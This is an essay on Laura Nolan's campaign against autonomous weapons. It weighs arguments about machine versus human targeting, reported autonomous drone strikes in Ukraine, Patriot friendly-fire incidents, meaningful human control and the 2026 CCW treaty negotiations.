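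No war is known to have started this way, but there have been false alarms. In 1979 American missile-warning computers reported a major Soviet attack after someone fed training data into them, and the United States began preparing to retaliate. Officers had minutes to check other sensors, and they found no missiles. A flash war might not allow even that much time. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) adds that if one side fields swarms that need no human approval, its rivals will feel compelled to automate their defences.

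Engineers could program weapons to wait before retaliating, and governments could keep them away from tense borders. The 2010 crash began to reverse after an exchange's automatic safeguard paused trading in one important contract for five seconds. But two hostile armies have no similar authority that can pause both sides' weapons, and each would worry that the other's would not wait.

### Whether machines need only be better than soldiers

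People make terrible mistakes too. In August 2021 American forces in Kabul followed an aid worker's car for about eight hours, mistook the water containers in it for explosives, and killed ten civilians, seven of them children. If machines made such mistakes half as often, using them would save lives. Nolan's list of ways software fails therefore cannot establish that software should not choose targets unless she also shows that people would do better.

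Wood argues that we should compare soldiers who have autonomous weapons with soldiers who have ordinary ones. He thinks a weapon's reliability depends on who uses it, for what task and where. A rifle that never jams in a laboratory may jam in a desert, and a trained marine who keeps it clean will get better results than a novice. The reliability of an autonomous weapon similarly depends on the people who maintain it, load it and decide where to send it. This is a sensible way to test weapons, but it provides little reassurance about cheap drones that end up with careless users.

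Heller (2023), a professor of international law, goes much further. He lists the biases that distort soldiers' judgement, finds that training does little to remove them, and concludes that, when it comes to obeying the laws of war, "humans are the problem, not the solution". He also thinks that identifying fighters and recognising surrender involve "little more than object recognition". He asks those who object to autonomous weapons on principle whether they would still ban them if a ban meant more civilian deaths.

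Schwarz and Renic (2025), in *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason*, reply that Heller compares real soldiers with imaginary machines. Both belong to ICRAC, the group Nolan joined. They point out that computer vision still has trouble with bad weather, changes of viewpoint and especially recognising what people are doing. They also trace two of Heller's accuracy figures to companies' publicity. One was a 94.78 per cent score for object recognition. The other, "nearly 95%", came from a promotional video for a system that looks for concealed weapons in places such as shopping malls and hotels.

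Even if a system really were 95 per cent accurate, most of the people it targeted could be civilians. Suppose that ten of the 1,000 people in a town are fighters, and that the system classifies fighters and civilians correctly 95 per cent of the time. It will pick out nine or ten fighters and about 50 civilians, so more than four-fifths of its targets will be civilians. A soldier with the same error rate would do no better, but nobody would let that soldier shoot people on sight.

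Schwarz and Renic are less convincing when they call the belief that machines will one day do better than people "an article of faith", because driverless cars have already outperformed people at one difficult and dangerous task. They are also making a prediction when they say autonomous weapons will make war more brutal, though the evidence for it is growing. Heller is right that the comparison between machines and people matters, but he has not shown that machines would do better.

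Critics also should not have to prove that every future weapon will fail. *Burden of Proof in the Autonomous Weapons Debate* argues against a ban, yet its author suspects that many weapons based on machine learning will fail proper tests, and that all of them might for a time. The article also warns that arms companies and interested militaries may then press for easier tests.

Nolan's argument also covers fewer weapons than her essay suggests. She told the Guardian that she did not want to ban guided missiles or missile defences because they are "under full human control", but some are not. As Wood notes, most navies have for decades had guns that can shoot down incoming missiles by themselves once switched on. They work well because few things at sea look like an incoming missile. Her objections are much stronger against weapons that search for people, or that search places where civilians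 live.

### Two reported attacks in Ukraine

In 2019 Nolan was mostly writing about weapons that did not yet exist. In 2026 journalists reported two attacks in which drones had apparently killed people without a human making the final choice of target.

Matthew Sparkes reported the earlier case in New Scientist in June. In about mid-2024, Ukrainian forces sent ten quadcopters towards Russian lines near Bakhmut in what their maker called "Terminator mode". Two Russian soldiers died, according to Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026). The source is Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone manufacturer with an interest in making his products seem capable, and Ukraine's government has not confirmed the test. In remarks quoted in AVbrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers*, he said that "everything it sees will be killed" and that there was no video link. Someone must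 therefore have established the deaths by other means.

If the account is accurate, the drones chose whom to kill within an area that people had selected. It does not show that the drones could tell a soldier from a civilian, since that was not part of their task. A year later the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* still judged that drones with machine vision could not distinguish targets on their own. A man surrendering to these drones, as the Russian soldier had done near the same town a year earlier, would presumably have died.

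The second report, by the New York Times in August 2026, rests on more physical evidence. On 6 July a Russian drone exploded by a petrol station in the city of Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians: Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, Oleksii Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpii, 48. Meduza (2026), a Russian news site based abroad, summarised the findings. The drone was one of about six, none of which was transmitting radio signals. Ukrainian investigators said the drones had cameras but no antennas for an operator, and carried small Nvidia computers that cost a few hundred dollars. The computer in the drone that struck the city was not encrypted, so the investigators could read the terrain images it used to navigate and the code showing which kinds of target to attack.

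Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the computers were its own, The Insider reported. This establishes what hardware the drones carried, but not how they chose their targets. The newspaper relied on Ukrainian officials and experts, who are on one side of the war, for its account of the targeting. Its reporters saw the wreckage of two similar drones, but the article does not show the drone that killed the three civilians.

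According to the Ukrainian account, a person had picked the petrol station and the software was meant to find propane tanks there. The drone failed to get past a nearby building and blew up before it reached them. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously*, writes that the operators "selected a target category, not a victim". Nobody chose the three people who died, and neither did the software. They died because the software steered badly and because somebody had sent a bomb to a petrol station in a city. If the drone had worked perfectly, it would have blown up the tanks and might have killed more people. The attack supports Nolan's warning that autonomous weapons malfunction in places full of civilians, but it is little evidence of whether a machine can recognise a civilian.

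Nolan also claims that militaries can only really test such weapons in combat. Ukraine says Russia has been testing autonomous drones in Zaporizhzhia since May 2026, and Mykhailo Fedorov, a former Ukrainian defence minister, said his country was testing its own in occupied Crimea. Nolan's claim is too strong, because an army could first run the software on drones that people control and compare its choices with theirs. That would expose many mistakes before the software could kill anyone, but it would not show how an enemy would adapt once the software was choosing targets.

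## Human control, the proposed treaty and Nolan's work at the UN

Nolan advocates an international treaty that would keep people in control of decisions to use force. Governments have discussed one since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 agreement that restricts weapons such as booby traps, incendiary bombs and blinding lasers. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, they began with three informal meetings of experts and set up a formal expert group in 2016. The convention's 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a new rule.

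Nolan came to these talks through ICRAC and the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, now called Stop Killer Robots. ICRAC dates from 2009 and brings together specialists in fields such as robotics and AI. It co-founded the campaign, which Mary Wareham of Human Rights Watch coordinated from its start in October 2012. The coalition had 86 member organisations when Nolan first appeared for it in 2018, and more than 250 by 2024.

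### Nolan's appearances at UN meetings

The campaign contacted Nolan after the New York Times published its feature on technology workers in October 2018. She told the Internet Health Report that when somebody asks you to come to the United Nations and explain why AI weapons are bad, "you say, 'Yes.'" Stop Killer Robots' flyer for a lunchtime briefing at the UN's Geneva office, *European views on the call to ban killer robots* (2018), listed her to give the concluding remarks on 21 November. It described her as a software engineer on a short sabbatical to write, speak in public and volunteer.

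The briefing was a side event, outside the official proceedings. Campaigners hold these events near the conference room for any diplomats who want to attend. Campaigners can also address governments in the formal sessions, but that week Wareham spoke there for the coalition, as Human Rights Watch's *Statement on the Way Forward* (2018) shows.

In March 2019 Nolan was one of six campaigners who gave short monologues at a public event in Berlin, according to Stop Killer Robots' *March 2019 Berlin global meeting* (2020). This was the campaign's own gathering, not a UN meeting. She returned to Geneva that November for the CCW's annual meeting. A flyer, Stop Killer Robots' *How to Ban Killer Robots, and Why It's Time* (2019), named her as one of four speakers at a side event on 13 November and said she led the campaign's work in Ireland. Wareham and Kantack's *Report on Activities* (2020) confirmed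 that the event took place and listed Nolan in ICRAC's delegation of three. The campaign presented a paper at the event on what a treaty should contain. The report does not record who said what, but Nolan very probably spoke.

There is less evidence that she briefed diplomats in New York. The Guardian's September 2019 article, which the South China Morning Post also ran as *Ex-Google worker calls for strict regulations to stop 'killer robots'*, said she had but gave no date or event. The campaign held a side event in New York the following month, but the technology worker on that panel was Liz O'Sullivan, who had resigned from Clarifai, the start-up that worked on Maven.

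In 2021, O'Sullivan told the journalist Julia Angwin that Nolan had "represented tech worker views at the CCW this year" (Angwin, 2021). O'Sullivan was in a good position to know as a fellow member of ICRAC, but she did not say whether Nolan had addressed a formal session.

ICRAC's website lists several UN submissions and statements under Nolan's name, but the byline shows whose account posted a text and is not evidence that she wrote or delivered it. One of the statements, from a New York meeting in May 2025, opens with the speaker introducing himself as Matthew Breay Bolton, an academic at Pace University. Neither the flyers nor the campaign's reports quote Nolan, so her essays and interviews are the best guide to what she told diplomats.

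### Twenty seconds to judge a target

The campaign's standard is "meaningful human control", which means that a person has the information, time and authority to decide whether to use force. Nolan explained what this requires in a 2020 essay, *AI Enabled Kill Webs and the Slippery Slope towards Autonomous Weapons Systems*. Her example was Project Convergence, a three-week US Army exercise that year. A computer network combined information from drones and other sources, picked out threats and showed them on a digital map. Soldiers could then attack with artillery or with a drone, whose missiles they could fire from a smartphone app. The Army boasted that it could detect a target and fire on it within 20 seconds.

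Nolan asked whether anyone could make a sound decision about a new target in 20 seconds, or whether the operator was only pressing an "I-believe button" to approve the software's choice. The operator would have even less time than that, because the network needs part of the 20 seconds to detect the target and pass on the data. She also thought an organisation trying to shorten the time between detection and destruction might not reward a soldier who paused to check.

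She found nothing in public accounts of the exercise about how the interface affected people's judgement, or whether the soldiers learned the software's weaknesses. The Defense Innovation Board, which advises the Pentagon, had recommended testing AI systems for a well-defined use, but the Army was pleased to have flown new equipment on a drone without "time-consuming safety recertifications".

Skipping paperwork is easier to defend in an experiment than in a war. The Army was also proud of reaching a speed of 20 seconds, but did not set it as a deadline for every operator. How much time someone needs depends on what they already know. A soldier who has watched an empty stretch of desert all morning may need only a moment to recognise an enemy tank there, but nobody can find out in 20 seconds whether an armed man is a fighter or is hunting rabbits. A treaty that only set a minimum number of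 seconds would not account for what the operator already knows.

Nolan conceded that Project Convergence was not quite an autonomous weapon, because a human still made a decision between the choice of target and firing, but she called it a significant step along a slippery slope towards one. A ban on weapons that fire by themselves would not affect it, so the campaign wants human control to be a general obligation instead of a rule about one technology. Such an obligation could also apply to the Maven Smart System, even though its users order the strikes themselves. This makes it far more demanding than a ban on "killer robots" and much harder for the United States to accept.

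### Patriot and the exemption for missile defence

Pressing the "I-believe button" is an example of automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's suggestion even when it is wrong. Some of the best-known military examples involve the Patriot, the missile-defence system that failed to fire in Dhahran in 1991. It fired at friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

On 23 March a Patriot battery near the Kuwaiti border classified a returning British Tornado as a missile attacking the battery's radar. The crew fired and killed both airmen. Britain's Ministry of Defence published its inquiry's findings in 2004. The crew had about a minute to decide. They had been trained to react quickly and trust the system, with little practice at spotting false alarms. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as it changed course. Automation bias was only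 part of the cause, because the Tornado's identification equipment was probably not working.

Ten days later, another Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Nathan White. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, describes the incident in *Army of None* (2018). The software had mistaken the jet for a ballistic missile, and an officer ordered the launchers to be ready in case they were needed. But the battery was in automatic mode, so it fired as soon as they were ready. The people in charge did not realise that their order would fire a missile, so nobody had accepted a bad suggestion to fire.

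These deaths are a problem for Nolan's view that missile defences should be exempt from a ban because people fully control them. Computing also quoted her as saying that "someone is ultimately accountable". Patriot had trained crews on both occasions, but they did not have full control. O'Sullivan gave Angwin better reasons for the exemption, saying that missile defences are stationary, do not target individuals, are limited in scope and always have somebody watching. But Patriot broadly fits that description too.

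Limits on a weapon's targets, location and period of use are a more promising basis for the exemption, though not all of them would have helped in 2003. A rule that Patriot may only attack missiles would have made little difference, because its software misidentified the aircraft as missiles. Limits on place and time would have been more useful. The Defense Science Board, another Pentagon advisory body, pointed out in 2005 that coalition aircraft had flown 41,000 sorties in a war with as many as 60 Patriot units. This gave the system millions of chances to misidentify a friendly aircraft, while it engaged only nine Iraqi ballistic missiles. Commanders could have kept their own aircraft out of certain areas, and allowed automatic fire only in those areas and only when they expected an attack.

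The best defence of the exemption is therefore that people can make a wrong shot unlikely, even if they do not control each shot. The campaign's proposed treaty allows for this. In a statement to the UN General Assembly that Human Rights Watch (2019) published, the campaign asked for rules on weapons whose sensors determine what to attack. The treaty would prohibit those that do not allow meaningful human control and impose obligations on the rest. A missile-defence system could stay legal, but its owner would have to train the crew properly and restrict how they used it.

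Diplomats in the CCW's expert group have considered similar limits. Stop Killer Robots (2025) welcomed draft wording that would restrict some uses to objects that are military "by nature", such as tanks and incoming missiles. A petrol station doesn't qualify even if an army sometimes refuels there, so this rule would have forbidden targets like the one in Zaporizhzhia. The campaign still wanted an explicit rule on weapons that attack people. Human Rights Watch later asked for a complete ban on those weapons, and for diplomats to restore a deleted requirement that a weapon's effects be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable to the people responsible for it. A ban on targeting people would still allow missile defences, without requiring anyone to claim that they are under full human control.

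### The case for a treaty and a taboo

In Benson's *A.I. experts say killer robots are the next 'weapons of mass destruction'*, Nolan said that countries should make autonomous weapons "taboo in the same way that chemical and biological weapons are". One of her reasons was that a despot needs to keep an army loyal, but could control a fleet of autonomous weapons with a few engineers. Another was that any military advantage would be brief, because many other countries would soon build or buy the same weapons, as they had with drones.

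Nolan does not expect every government to obey a treaty at once. She told the Internet Health Report that arms control is more complicated than a fixed law that everybody follows, and that moral norms can work without being written down. Her example was the strong norm against using nuclear weapons, which has held even though several countries have them.

The ban on chemical weapons is an encouraging precedent. The convention came into force in 1997, almost every country has joined, and in 2023 inspectors confirmed the destruction of the last stockpiles that members had declared. Syria used chemical weapons after joining, but such attacks are rare. But chemical weapons were easier to give up because wind can blow gas back at the army that released it and soldiers can protect themselves with masks and suits. Autonomous drones, by contrast, are attractive because they keep working when the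 enemy jams their radio link. Countries also refrain from using nuclear weapons largely because they fear retaliation, which is a weaker deterrent to using a small drone.

Landmines may be a better comparison, since many armies still find them useful. Wareham told Benson that the United States had largely stopped using them without signing the 1997 treaty. But the norm against landmines weakened as the danger of a large war grew. In 2024 the United States agreed to give Ukraine anti-personnel mines, and in 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided to leave the treaty because they feared Russia. A taboo on autonomous weapons would face the same pressure from the start.

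Nolan's prediction that the technology would spread has held up well, as the cheap computers in the Zaporizhzhia drones suggest. But that spread is a poor reason for one country to give up the weapons alone, because even a short-lived advantage can decide a war, and the country would have to fight rivals that still had them. Her argument better supports a treaty that rival countries also join, which they are unlikely to do unless they can detect cheating.

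Compliance with the treaty would be difficult to verify. The same drone could need a pilot or choose its own targets, depending on its software. An inspector could not see the difference from outside, no army wants to show its targeting code to an enemy, and engineers could change the code after the inspector had left. Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann, two members of ICRAC, proposed in 2013 that weapons keep tamper-resistant records of each attack and the person who ordered it, which investigators could check after an alleged violation. This would help an honest government show that it had complied, but a dishonest one could build weapons that kept no records.

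Wreckage can also provide evidence, as it did in Zaporizhzhia. It may reveal that an army is using forbidden weapons regularly, but not that it has a secret stockpile. The Soviet Union joined the 1972 ban on biological weapons, which had no inspectors, and went on to run an enormous secret programme. The CCW's 1995 ban on blinding lasers has no inspectors either, but armies have largely kept to it. Verification problems are a good reason to expect some cheating, but they do not make a treaty worthless.

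The United States and Russia had a more basic objection, that existing law was enough. Wareham and Kantack, summarising their opponents' views, report that both countries used this argument in November 2019 to oppose a binding treaty and even a political declaration. Britain made the same case in a December 2018 reply published by UNA-UK, a British charity that supports the UN. The government said that existing humanitarian law was "sufficient to control and regulate" autonomous weapons. It thought these weapons could not distinguish civilians or weigh harm to them as the law requires, and so would very probably be illegal already.

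This argument has some merit, because armies must already spare civilians, whatever weapon they use, and a government that ignores the existing rules may well ignore new ones. But governments that think existing law is enough do not agree on what it permits. Britain thought autonomous weapons were probably illegal, while a 2012 Pentagon directive, revised in 2023, allowed them after review by senior officials. Some of this disagreement was about definitions, because Britain had a more sophisticated machine in mind. Each government also judges the legality of its own weapons, usually in secret. A treaty could at least make governments agree on which weapons they mean and what people must control.

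### The November 2026 review conference

In October 2019 the campaign counted 30 countries in favour of a ban, including China, which wanted to forbid the use of fully autonomous weapons but not their development or production. Support for some kind of new rules has grown since then. In 2023, according to Stop Killer Robots' *The story so far*, 152 countries voted for a General Assembly resolution on the dangers of autonomous weapons, with four against and 11 abstaining. Such resolutions do not create binding law. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, called for a treaty by 2026, and campaigners hoped that the CCW's review conference in Geneva in November 2026 would at least agree to negotiate one. The expert group had adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September, according to a United Nations transcript.

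About 100 countries wanted binding rules, according to Geo News' *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026). Seven of them, including Nolan's country, Ireland, had formally proposed negotiations. *'You cannot hold a machine accountable'* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes how Russia objected to the agenda on the first day, blocked formal negotiations all week and kept out observers, including the European Union. Diplomats had to carry on informally. The United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines. Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel also resisted binding rules, according to two EU diplomats, while France suggested a document that was only partly binding.

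Negotiators announced a deal at 4.30 a.m. on Saturday 21 November. Governments will "elaborate" an instrument on autonomous weapons, and a group of experts will report back in 2028. The decision does not specify whether the instrument will be legally binding. Ireland, Brazil, Belgium and Austria softened their demands in the last hours because they feared leaving with nothing.

The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called the result "a significant step forward" in a press release reproduced in Ziegler's *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026). Stop Killer Robots complained of a "watered-down mandate", according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The new mandate is a small step forward. Since 2023 the experts' job had been to formulate "elements of an instrument" without prejudging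 its nature. They can now work on the instrument itself, but its legal force remains unsettled, and any member can still block the text in 2028.

Governments could also negotiate a treaty outside the CCW, as they did for landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. Human Rights Watch has suggested this route for autonomous weapons, and O'Sullivan said in 2021 that the campaign was starting to think about working outside the convention. A separate treaty would not need Russia's consent and could ban weapons that target people. But Russia, the United States and Israel would probably stay out, at least at first. The treaty would then influence them mainly through the moral norm Nolan hopes for, and only if governments that used these weapons lost allies or support at home.
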